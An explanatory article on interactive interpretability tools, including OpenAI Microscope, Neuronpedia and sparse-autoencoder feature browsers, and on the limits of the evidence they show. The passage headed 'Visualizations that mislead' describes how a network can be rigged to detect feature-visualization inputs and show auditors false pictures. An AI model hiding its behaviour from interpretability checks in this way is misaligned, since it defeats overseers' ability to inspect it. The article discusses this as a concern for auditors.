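# Interactive tools published with interpretability research: using, checking and maintaining them

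## What these tools are and what a reader can do with them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many intermediate calculations arranged in layers. A training process shapes those calculations by adjusting the network's numerical parameters until the outputs are right. Because no engineer writes the calculations, researchers have to work out afterwards what the network is doing. Interpretability researchers often publish a web tool with their papers. The simplest tools let a reader look up the parts of the network that a paper discusses. Others also let the reader run the network on new text or alter its internals.

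Many findings concern very small parts of a network. When the AI company OpenAI announced Microscope, an online collection of pictures of the units inside image-recognition networks, it gave a sample claim about InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier. The claim was that unit 447 of layer 4c detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (unit 373) and a window detector (unit 237) in layer 4b. For this to be true, each of the three units has to respond to what its name suggests, and the car unit has to draw on the other two, but any of these conditions could fail while the rest hold.

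Establishing what even one unit detects takes a good deal of evidence. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that a family of InceptionV1 units detects curves. Images optimised to excite such a unit contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. Artificial curves excite it only near one orientation. When the researchers rotate a photograph, the unit's response gradually fades as the unit for the next angle begins to respond. The other three arguments come from the connections between units. The incoming weights form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. The later units that use the output detect shapes such as circles and spirals. A version with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. Even with this evidence, the researchers allowed that the units might occasionally fire for something else.

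A printed figure shows only a few examples, and the author chose them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that the units they examined at length were "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". That was reasonable, since they aimed to show that such units exist. But their main collection held 4,096 units, and eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described collections of roughly one, four and 34 million. A reader with only the figures cannot tell whether the hundredth-best example still fits the description, whether a neighbouring unit does the same job, or whether the typical unit is as easy to interpret. Sometimes the reader cannot even tell which network a figure shows. OpenAI noted that InceptionV1 exists in five versions, which is one reason Microscope gives every unit its own link.

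### One feature, from activation to steering

The basic terms are easiest to learn from a small language model, such as the single-layer one that Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained. It reads text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The middle of the model contains a block of 512 neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. For each token, every neuron computes one number, its activation. Researchers say a neuron is firing when its activation is high.

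Neuron 489 in this model fires on a mixture of languages other than English. Arabic script makes up only a small part of that mixture, so the neuron's firing reveals little about whether the model has detected Arabic. Other neurons respond to less closely related inputs. One responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

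The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, but any one input contains only a few of them, so the network can store each as an overlapping pattern across several neurons. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer and spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs in the next. This causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

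Bricken and colleagues found a second cause that doesn't require crowding. Suppose a model has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that context's token correctly and guesses among three tokens in the other three, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the ambiguous neuron that fires for two contexts.

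If concepts sit in patterns across neurons, then the patterns are the thing to look for. A feature is such a pattern: a direction in the model's activations that is meant to stand for one concept. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. In the Anthropic example the SAE approximates the list of 512 neuron activations, x, as

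x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆(x)d₄₀₉₆

where b is a fixed offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is the activation of that feature. The SAE computes f(x) as a weighted sum of the neuron activations and replaces any negative result with zero. Training penalises two things, errors in the reconstruction and the total amount of feature activation, and the second penalty leaves most features at zero on any given token. Nothing in this procedure refers to concepts. People, or other language models, have to supply the meanings afterwards.

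Feature 3450 is the Arabic-script feature. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the three largest contributions are negative. Tokens in Arabic script make up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. A web tool typically has a feature page that shows the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, called its top-activating examples. The page also shows the output tokens that the feature promotes, figures on how often it fires and, often, an automatic label, which is a short description written by a language model.

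So far this shows only when the feature fires. To find out what it does, Bricken and colleagues set it to zero while the model processed Arabic text, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also gave the model the numbers from one to ten, held the feature at its highest recorded value, and checked that the continuation fitted their interpretation. This is called steering, which means changing a model's activations along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain the same operation using a feature for cats. The experimenter raises the feature's activation, lets the SAE rebuild the full list of activations from the altered features, and puts that list back into the model.

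An SAE reconstructs the activations it is given, using a few active features. A transcoder, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it, is similar but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, also using a few active features. Each feature therefore represents part of the layer's computation, and researchers can work out how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a variant of the transcoder to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced other features and the output on one prompt.

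All of this assumes that neurons make poor units of study, and recent work has weakened that assumption. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders and found many features that closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In the models' later layers, these features account for roughly half or more of all feature activity. At their strongest activations, neurons responded to a single concept about as consistently as transcoder features did. Neurons did worse when the researchers sampled from the whole range of activations, and transcoders kept a large advantage on very specific concepts. For common two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, and the chosen neuron almost never did. A web tool that shows only top-activating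 examples will therefore make a neuron seem to respond to a single concept more consistently than it does.

### The main tools

OpenAI released Microscope, which covers vision models, in April 2020 (InfoQ, 2020). Similar collections for the neurons of language models followed, including Neuroscope and DeepDecipher. Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) built DeepDecipher to gather the results of several methods in one place. Browsers for SAE features date from October 2023, when Anthropic published one alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*.

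Neuronpedia, which the engineer Johnny Lin created in 2023, is an open-source site that hosts features from many research groups and lets visitors search more than 50 million of them. Anthropic published an interactive interface for attribution graphs in March 2025. Two months later it released open-source code for making such graphs, with a public interface on Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists demonstrations of newer methods, including one that translates a model's activations into plain English and another that displays the concepts a model "holds in mind" at each token.

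### Four degrees of access

Researchers who have a network on their own machines can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. Readers of the resulting paper get only as much of this access as the publisher provides. Their access can be divided into four levels: browsing stored results, entering new input, intervening in the model, and downloading everything to rerun it.

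Browsing is the least demanding use for both publisher and reader. The publisher runs the network once over a large body of text or images and saves the results, which the website fetches on request. Readers can then check whether an author's examples are typical of the unit and whether other units behave the same way. For instance, a reader who browses the Arabic feature can see that it does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that a different feature does.

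Readers who browse these tools still have to trust the choice of data, which can greatly affect what they see. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 of the language model BERT, whose top-activating sentences in one dataset strongly suggested song titles. In a second dataset, of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles, and a third dataset suggested a third meaning. Many other neurons behaved similarly. The size of the dataset also matters. One Neuronpedia feature page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about three million tokens, so a concept that turns up once in ten million tokens will probably have no examples there.

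A striking page can also lead readers to conclude too much. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) lists three assumptions that pictures of single units encourage: that the picture represents the unit's general behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the unit's behaviour represents the network's. Readers cannot establish the second or third by browsing.

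To enter new input, a reader needs live inference, where a server runs the model on the reader's text instead of showing stored results. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes a box on every feature page for this purpose. Live inference is useful for testing claims about when a feature fires, and especially for refuting them, because one well-chosen sentence can be enough. Templeton and colleagues tested new inputs on a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. These results ruled out "typing errors" as a description, and they settled on errors in code. Stored examples might have hinted at this, but they needed new input to test the competing descriptions deliberately.

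The visitor still has to trust that the server correctly runs the stated model and SAE. Some results on interactive sites are also saved copies from earlier runs. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, the site saves the results of searches and steering runs and shows the saved copy to anyone who opens the page later, because a new run would take about ten more seconds and occupy its processors. It does not save one-off tests of a single feature. A shared link to a steering result therefore shows one past run, and a reader who doubts the result can start a new one.

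Even a perfect record of when a feature fires doesn't show whether the model uses it. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it could pick up regularities in the text that don't affect the model's output. Testing whether a feature has an effect requires intervening on it. In the best-known case, Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its maximum recorded activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction is related to the bridge, but weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because ordinary text never activated it anywhere near that strongly. Setting a feature to zero on text where it normally fires tests that role more directly.

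Attribution graphs depend on intervention even more, because they depict a substitute for the original model, in which transcoder features replace the MLP layers. In a test on an 18-layer model, the best substitute, running on its own, agreed with the original about the most likely next token in half of the cases. Each graph adds corrections that make the outputs match exactly on its prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues stress that the same output can come from a different mechanism. They therefore changed features in the original model, compared the effects with the graph's predictions, and found broad agreement with some deviations. Neuronpedia's public interface lets visitors run a version of this test by steering individual nodes of a graph or groups of them, but only with the layers, strengths and settings that it exposes.

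A reader can't use a single interactive page to check general claims about features, such as how many match a neuron or whether a second training run would find the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski could check such claims because they had the transcoders and the underlying models, and could train more transcoders. Downloads make this kind of work possible. Google's *Gemma Scope* page, for example, offers the weights, code and documentation for SAEs and transcoders on every layer of the Gemma 3 models. A reader who downloads these no longer has to trust the publisher's server or choice of examples, but still depends on the decisions that went into training the SAE unless they train another. This work takes labour and computing time. One reason OpenAI gave for publishing Microscope was that visualizing a network systematically can take hundreds of processor hours.

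Downloading also requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. Claude 3 Sonnet is not one, and Templeton and colleagues withheld its size and the units on some of their plots. Neuronpedia's attribution graph page has a similar limit. When *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced the page, a visitor could type any prompt and get a graph for Google's open-weight Gemma-2-2B within seconds. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same interface offered only the graphs from Anthropic's paper. A reader who doubts a Gemma graph can therefore vary the prompt and try again, but for a Haiku graph has to rely on the experiments that Anthropic chose to run.

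## Looking up a neuron in a vision model: OpenAI Microscope

Microscope was an online library of pictures of the layers and neurons in image classifiers. OpenAI chose a small set of networks that interpretability researchers often study, made pictures for every layer and neuron it considered significant, and gave each neuron its own link. Visitors picked a "location" (a place in a network) and a "technique" (the type of picture to view there). According to InfoQ, the site offered synthetic images that excite a unit, dataset images that make it fire strongly, and plots of its responses to families of artificial images.

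The first release included either eight or nine networks. OpenAI gave the number as eight in the opening sentence of its announcement and as nine further down. InfoQ and Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) both gave eight, but they may have copied the opening sentence. No source explains the difference.

The networks and Lucid, the software that generated the pictures, were already public, but OpenAI argued that Microscope was useful because making the pictures was tedious. With stored pages, exploring neurons took seconds instead of minutes. OpenAI called this speed essential to discovering unexpected units such as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other and seem to help locate the edges of objects. OpenAI also argued that the permanent links prevent confusion about which neuron is under discussion,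 and that the stored pictures save other groups hundreds of processor hours.

### Optimising an image to excite a unit

The synthetic images are called feature visualizations. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the method that Lucid implements. The method keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of ordinary training.

Most of their pictures target a channel. In this type of network a channel is one detector that the network applies at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of activations. Let a(x) be the average of that grid for an image x. The program starts with random noise and computes the gradient of a, which gives the amount by which a would rise if each pixel changed slightly. It then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises a:

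x ← x + η∇a(x)

where η sets the size of the step. The researchers used a refined version of this update and repeated it 2,560 times.

Without further measures, the image fills with fine-grained noise that excites the channel strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. The researchers suppressed this noise in two ways. At every step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to five degrees and shifts it again, so that only patterns that still excite the channel after these changes are strengthened. The program also adjusts the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image, rather than the pixels themselves, after removing the usual correlations between colours. This makes fine noise less likely to dominate.

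Some of what a reader sees therefore comes from these constraints and not from the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects to hand-designed constraints in general for this reason and proposes an alternative. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already acknowledged this problem with the strongest constraint, a learned model of what realistic images look like. This constraint produces the most photographic pictures, but a reader may not know which parts came from the network under study.

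A single optimised image can also suggest too narrow a description of a unit. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, the image suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, so the researchers changed their description to fur texture. The dataset images supported this description, since one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. However, rewarding differences can add unrelated details to the images.

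Searching a dataset for images that excite the unit would be much simpler than optimising an image. The argument for optimisation is that photographs mix what causes the activation with things that merely accompany it. A dog's eyes usually appear with a dog's face, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit detects. An optimised image should contain only what raised the activation.

### The car detector

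In OpenAI's sample claim about InceptionV1, the car detector is 4c:447, its wheel detector is 4b:373, and its window detector is 4b:237. The prefixes 4c and 4b are short for the layers mixed4c and mixed4b. *Summit* (2019) lists nine such layers, from mixed3a to mixed5b, with mixed4b immediately before mixed4c.

A reader could check the three names by comparing the optimised images with the dataset images on each unit's page. Differences between them could show that a name needs correcting. If the dataset images for 4c:447 included buses and trains, "car" would be too narrow. If they all showed cars but the optimised image contained only shiny curved metal, the unit might detect bodywork rather than whole cars.

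Only the connection weights, not the pictures, can show whether the network builds the car unit from the other two. An optimised image for 4c:447 could be full of wheels even if the unit got its wheel signal from another channel in 4b, and 4b:373 could be a perfect wheel detector with no influence on 4c:447. Between two channels in neighbouring layers, the weights form a small grid, such as five by five, with one number for each relative position. A positive number means the earlier channel excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative number means it inhibits it.

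Olah and colleagues described the car unit's connections in *Zoom In*, an article published in the online journal Distill about a month before Microscope appeared. The unit responds to wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. This description is more specific than the sample claim because it includes the arrangement of the parts. Anyone with the network can test it by editing the connection weights and checking whether the unit's response changes as predicted. The published grids simplify the connections, however. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate step, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring an operation that sets negative values to zero.

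Distill also published interactive diagrams in which clicking a neuron showed its 50 strongest connections in the layer before and the layer after. The diagrams covered only the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, which end before layer 4b, so a reader who doubted the published account of the car example had to load the network and extract the weights.

In the next layer, no neuron's page corresponds to "car", because superposition spreads the car signal over several units. Early layers have similar gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found features for curves at orientations between those of the known curve neurons.

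### Unit pages with names attached

Microscope's readers had to work out from its pictures what each unit detects. Network Dissection, an MIT project from 2017, had named each unit automatically. It used images in which people had outlined examples of many concepts, pixel by pixel. For each unit and concept, the program compared the area where the unit fires with the outlined area. The score is the overlap of the two areas divided by their combined area, so a perfect match scores 1.

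The scores can be very low. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, published a page for the 96 units of one network's first convolutional layer, and only 13 of them reach the project's threshold of 0.04. The best match, for "veined" texture, scores 0.11. The other 83 units are still labeled, including four whose best match is "ball pit" at 0.02 or 0.03, and a reader who looked only at the labels would mistake these weak matches for findings.

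The method also can't name anything outside its list of concepts. For example, researchers cataloguing InceptionV1's early layers found a unit that seemed to detect whiskers pointing left, but its best match was "cat". Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) add in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that matching a listed concept and being understandable to people are different properties that don't always occur together.

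### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

If an optimised image shows people what excites a unit, they should be able to predict the unit's response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with ten people and units from InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant studied nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new photographs excites it more. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had meant ordinary photographs as a simple baseline, but with these as the reference images, participants were right 92% of the time and answered faster.

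Picking especially interpretable units by hand made no significant difference. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. A possible objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test items are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are supposed to cover natural images, and most readers of a Microscope page would want explanations that do.

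Colin and colleagues found a more serious problem with the two-choice format. They ran a similar test on two other networks but replaced the most exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other because they could still rule out the wrong photograph by noticing what the unit does not respond to. Raw scores from such tests therefore overstate how well people understand a unit. The advantage of photographs probably still holds, because photographs also led by 73% to about 65% when Borowski and colleagues ran a version with one exciting image and no unexciting ones.

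Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim about causes directly. They took a photograph that strongly excites an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and one with the patch where it reduced it least. The participants, 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers serving as experts, had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. Crowdworkers scored about 67% with optimised images, 66–67% with other reference images and 60% with none. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible scored 63%. If optimised images isolated causes better than photographs do, crowdworkers should have scored higher with them on this task. However, patches of one fixed size remove causes only crudely, so a finer test might still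 find a small advantage.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the two-choice test to 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every comparison. For two of the networks, they made the task slightly harder by drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Scores fell sharply with photographs and fell close to chance with optimised images. Someone who has studied a unit's page may therefore recognise the images that activate it most but fail to predict its response to slightly less extreme ones.

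Testing a whole catalogue this way would be expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that InceptionV1 alone, with roughly 7,000 units, would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Readers' own sense of having understood a page is not a reliable substitute for testing. Colin and colleagues showed people optimised images, photographs and heatmaps for features from six newer networks, and asked them to describe each feature or to click where it would fire in a new photograph. People described DINOv2's features with the most confidence but located them least accurately.

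### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an optimised image can be unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs. The optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, so a small classifier can tell the two kinds of input apart. They built one that was right 99.49% of the time into InceptionV1 as a switch. The altered unit copies the network's feather unit when the input is a photograph and the doughnut unit when the input is an image under optimisation, so the procedure produces a picture of doughnuts. When they altered the whole final layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

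Doing this requires access to the network. It is a concern for an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide, but much less so for readers of Microscope, which covered networks that many people had already studied.

Those readers have more reason to worry about the result of a check that Geirhos and colleagues ran on the unaltered InceptionV1. They used final-layer units because each is known to stand for one class of object. At every earlier layer, they compared the activations from a class's optimised image with those from real photographs of the class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means only as similar as photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The optimised image therefore activates the right final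 unit, but the network mostly processes it differently from a photograph on the way there. The check didn't cover units in middle layers, such as 4c:447, so we don't know whether their optimised images have the same problem.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs excite a unit most and least, and how strongly, guarantees very little about its response to other inputs. For any method of predicting activations from this information, some possible unit has the same extremes but makes the prediction wrong, on some input, by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint would have no larger a worst-case error. Real units may be more predictable than this worst case, and participants in the two-choice experiments did learn something from optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and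 always alongside dataset examples.

### Microscope's present state and its successors

OpenAI wrote on its website that Microscope's main value lay in "persistent, shared artifacts", as quoted in The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020). OpenAI planned to add more networks and techniques within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that researchers later used Microscope to study CLIP, an OpenAI vision system, and found neurons that respond to abstract concepts, not only to particular visual features.

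No available source shows whether the Microscope site still works or when OpenAI last changed it. OpenAI's announcement still linked to the site in August 2026, but the link may not work. Anyone who cites a Microscope page should therefore save the pictures and record the exact version of the network.

An independent rebuild of Microscope for InceptionV1 appeared in 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. For each neuron, it has space for one optimised image and the ten photographs that activate the neuron most, ranked by activation. The photographs come from ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set, and each appears beside a crop of the region most responsible for the activation. The developer describes the pictures as evidence, not definitive labels, and has published the underlying dataset. A reader could use the rebuild to question the name "wheel detector", but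 it has no connection weights, so they could not check what the network builds from that neuron. The ten photographs also show only the neuron's strongest activations, where it is easiest to interpret.

Readers who can program can get around this last limit. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, the researchers divided the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and drew random photographs from each. They made their optimised images with Lucent, a software library with its own copy of InceptionV1, which they had to modify slightly. Copies of the same network can differ, so a reader who regenerates a picture should first check that the unit number still refers to the same unit.

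Many newer image models are based on vision transformers. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left transformers out of their 2023 tests of optimised images because researchers had no generally accepted way of making such images for them. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) have since proposed a single optimisation method for both vision transformers and older networks like InceptionV1.

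## Building a browser for sparse autoencoder features

A browser for SAE features works much like Microscope, with a stored page for each unit. A program can adjust a pixel slightly to see whether a unit responds more, but it can't do this with a word, so these browsers rely on passages from an existing body of text, called a corpus. What a reader sees depends heavily on which passages the publisher ran through the model and which it kept.

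### Choosing the model, the layer and the SAE

An SAE usually covers one place in one model. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so the SAE took less compute to train, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a point five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4, where they expected many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. A browser that covers a single layer can't show how the model computes a feature or what later layers do with it.

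The number of features matters too, because many of them may never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire over ten million tokens. They found that 2% of features were dead in their SAE with one million features, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. If a browser had a page for every feature in the largest SAE, about two-thirds of the pages would be empty. Gao and colleagues kept the figure to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, partly by adding a term to the training objective that makes dead features help reconstruct what the live ones miss.

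Publishers often report how much of the model's performance an SAE preserves, but this figure depends greatly on the baseline. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction, which preserved 98.2% of the performance relative to setting those activations to zero. But zeroing the residual stream severely damages a model's predictions, so even a poor SAE would score well. They preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction. The estimate was 10% of GPT-4's training compute. By that measure the SAE misses a lot, and the browser has no feature pages for what it misses.

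The type of SAE determines what counts as firing. In Anthropic's SAEs, any positive activation counts. Gao and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. Google used JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero, for Gemma Scope, its collection of SAEs for the open-weight Gemma 2 models. Both types remove weak activations, which are usually the hardest to interpret. This makes the pages more consistent, but on a TopK page a zero may only mean that other features fired more strongly.

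### Running the corpus

A small corpus can leave rare features without any examples, and the size of the risk is easy to calculate. Neuronpedia's page for a feature of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with public weights, gives the corpus as 24,576 passages of 128 tokens. A page for Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, gives 238,145 passages of 512 tokens. The totals are

24,576 × 128 ≈ 3.1 million tokens

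238,145 × 512 ≈ 122 million tokens

A feature that fires once per ten million tokens should fire about 0.3 times in the smaller corpus and 12 times in the larger. If the firings were independent, the probability of missing the feature entirely would be e^(−0.31), or 73%, in the smaller corpus and about one in 200,000 in the larger. Real firings cluster, because a passage on a rare subject tends to mention it repeatedly, so such features will be missing from both corpora more often than this.

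Feature 447 in the GPT-2 release has an empty page, with no known activations and a density of 0.000%. Density is the share of tokens on which a feature fires. But 3.1 million tokens are too few to show that the feature is dead by the ten-million-token test. Even a feature that fires on average once per million tokens would have about a 4% chance of an empty page.

With a corpus of three million tokens, a reader can't tell whether an empty page belongs to a dead feature, an artefact of training the SAE or a feature for a real but rare concept. Bricken and colleagues checked the 4,096 features of their main SAE on 100 million examples and found that 168 never fired and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. In several of their SAEs, the features formed two clusters by how often they fired. In one, the clusters centred on roughly one firing per hundred thousand tokens and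 one per ten million. Almost all the features they inspected in the more frequent cluster were interpretable, and almost none in the rarer one were. They suspected that training the SAE had created the rarer cluster and that nothing in the model corresponded to it.

Passage length also limits what a browser can show. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens and warned that these may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. For instance, a feature that tracks a promise made a page earlier would have nothing to respond to.

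The subject matter should also suit the model. For an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model, Neuronpedia used two collections of chatbot conversations. Templeton and colleagues took their examples from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and The Pile, a public research corpus, without its books3 portion. They acknowledged that, without Anthropic's internal training data, the examples may not clearly show features that specialise in the dialogue format used to fine-tune Claude. A reader could mistake such a feature for one that detects interviews or online help forums, because those are the closest matches in the corpus.

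### Deciding which examples to keep

Saving everything would take too much space. The Gemma Scope 2 SAE has 262,144 features, so at two bytes per activation the full record would occupy

262,144 × 122 million × 2 bytes ≈ 64 terabytes

Nearly all of these numbers would be zero. Templeton and colleagues reported fewer than 300 active features per token in their SAEs. If the same held here, saving only the non-zero values would take about 220 gigabytes, at two bytes for each value and four for the feature's index. That is manageable for one SAE, but *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features across the ten models in the whole release. The pages also need the surrounding text in a form that loads quickly. Browsers therefore keep only a sample of examples for each feature.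 One feature in this SAE, with the automatic label "the concept of drift", fires on 0.004% of tokens, or roughly 4,900 in the corpus, so fifty examples would cover about 1% of them.

The program can find each feature's strongest examples by keeping a short list and replacing the weakest entry whenever a stronger one turns up. Sampling weaker examples takes more work. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. Templeton and colleagues also sampled from evenly spaced ranges. The maximum isn't known until the program has processed the whole corpus, so the program has to make a second pass or hold a larger random sample until the end.

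Showing random and weaker examples as well as the strongest ones is worth the extra work. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a feature in GPT-2 Small that fires on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest examples are highly repetitive, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers and chess moves, and a reader who saw only those would call it a repetition feature. Random examples of text where it fires mostly look unrelated to repetition and to one another. In other cases, weaker examples broaden a description without contradicting it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires most strongly on the bridge and more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions.

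Equal intervals can also mislead, because most activations may fall in the lowest one. Suppose 90% of a feature's activations are in that interval and only 40% of those fit the description, while all the stronger ones fit. If a page showed the same number of examples from each of the 11 intervals, about 95% of the examples would fit, although the true share is 46%. A histogram of activation strengths lets a reader correct for this. Bricken and colleagues argue that getting the strong activations right matters most, since they affect the model's predictions more. That is a fair defence of the design for studying what the feature does, but 46% is the relevant number for someone who wants to use the feature as a detector.

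Bricken and colleagues used these intervals to compare features with neurons. One of them scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Their browser can sort features randomly, so readers can repeat the exercise on their own sample.

### Adding output tokens and an address

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its final internal state by a large matrix and gets one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A publisher can multiply a feature's direction by the same matrix:

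w = dU

Here d is the feature's direction, U is the output matrix, and each number in w estimates how much one token's score rises when the feature's activation rises by one. The page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest numbers. Bricken and colleagues studied an MLP layer, so they first passed the direction through that layer's output weights and an approximation of the model's final normalisation step. They then shifted all the numbers so that the median was zero, which doesn't change the probabilities because every score moves by the same amount.

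This calculation uses no text, so even a feature that never fires gets a list. The list for GPT-2's empty feature 447 has " Bunny" first and " eleph" third, but the feature has no examples to support a guess that it concerns animals. For the drift feature, three of the top ten tokens are "drifted", "drifts" and "driftwood", and several others are Japanese or Hebrew characters and fragments of unrelated words.

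The drift feature comes from layer 16, and the calculation ignores what later layers do with it. The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues has no later layers, so their lists should be more accurate. They point out that even there a list can overstate a feature's influence, because the effect may be too small to matter or the feature may fire only where other features have already made the listed tokens very unlikely. Their browser therefore also shows how the model's predictions on the stored passages change when the feature is set to zero. OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 and GPT-2 Small shows similar results. This is better evidence, but each test requires running the rest of the model again, which means more than five million extra runs for 262,144 features with 20 passages each.

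Finally, each page needs a permanent address. In Anthropic's notation, A/1/2357 means feature 2357 from training run 1 on model A. The run has to be included because feature numbers mean nothing outside it. For example, the Arabic-script feature is A/1/3450, but its closest match in a second model that differs only in its random starting values is B/1/1334. Neuronpedia's addresses likewise contain the model, the SAE and the feature number. Its GPT-2 page also records the SAE's exact location in the model, the type of SAE, the numerical precision and the corpus. The only configuration the Gemma page gives is the corpus and the location of the SAE's files, so a reader who wanted to reproduce the page would have to look in those files for the rest.

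Publishers can reuse existing code for some of this. In *SAE Visualizer*, McDougall (2024) released *sae-vis*, a package that produces pages modelled on Anthropic's and adds a view that ranks the features that respond to a given prompt. McDougall no longer actively maintains it, but the package refers users to SAELens, a larger library that contains its own version of the code.

### What the publishers withheld

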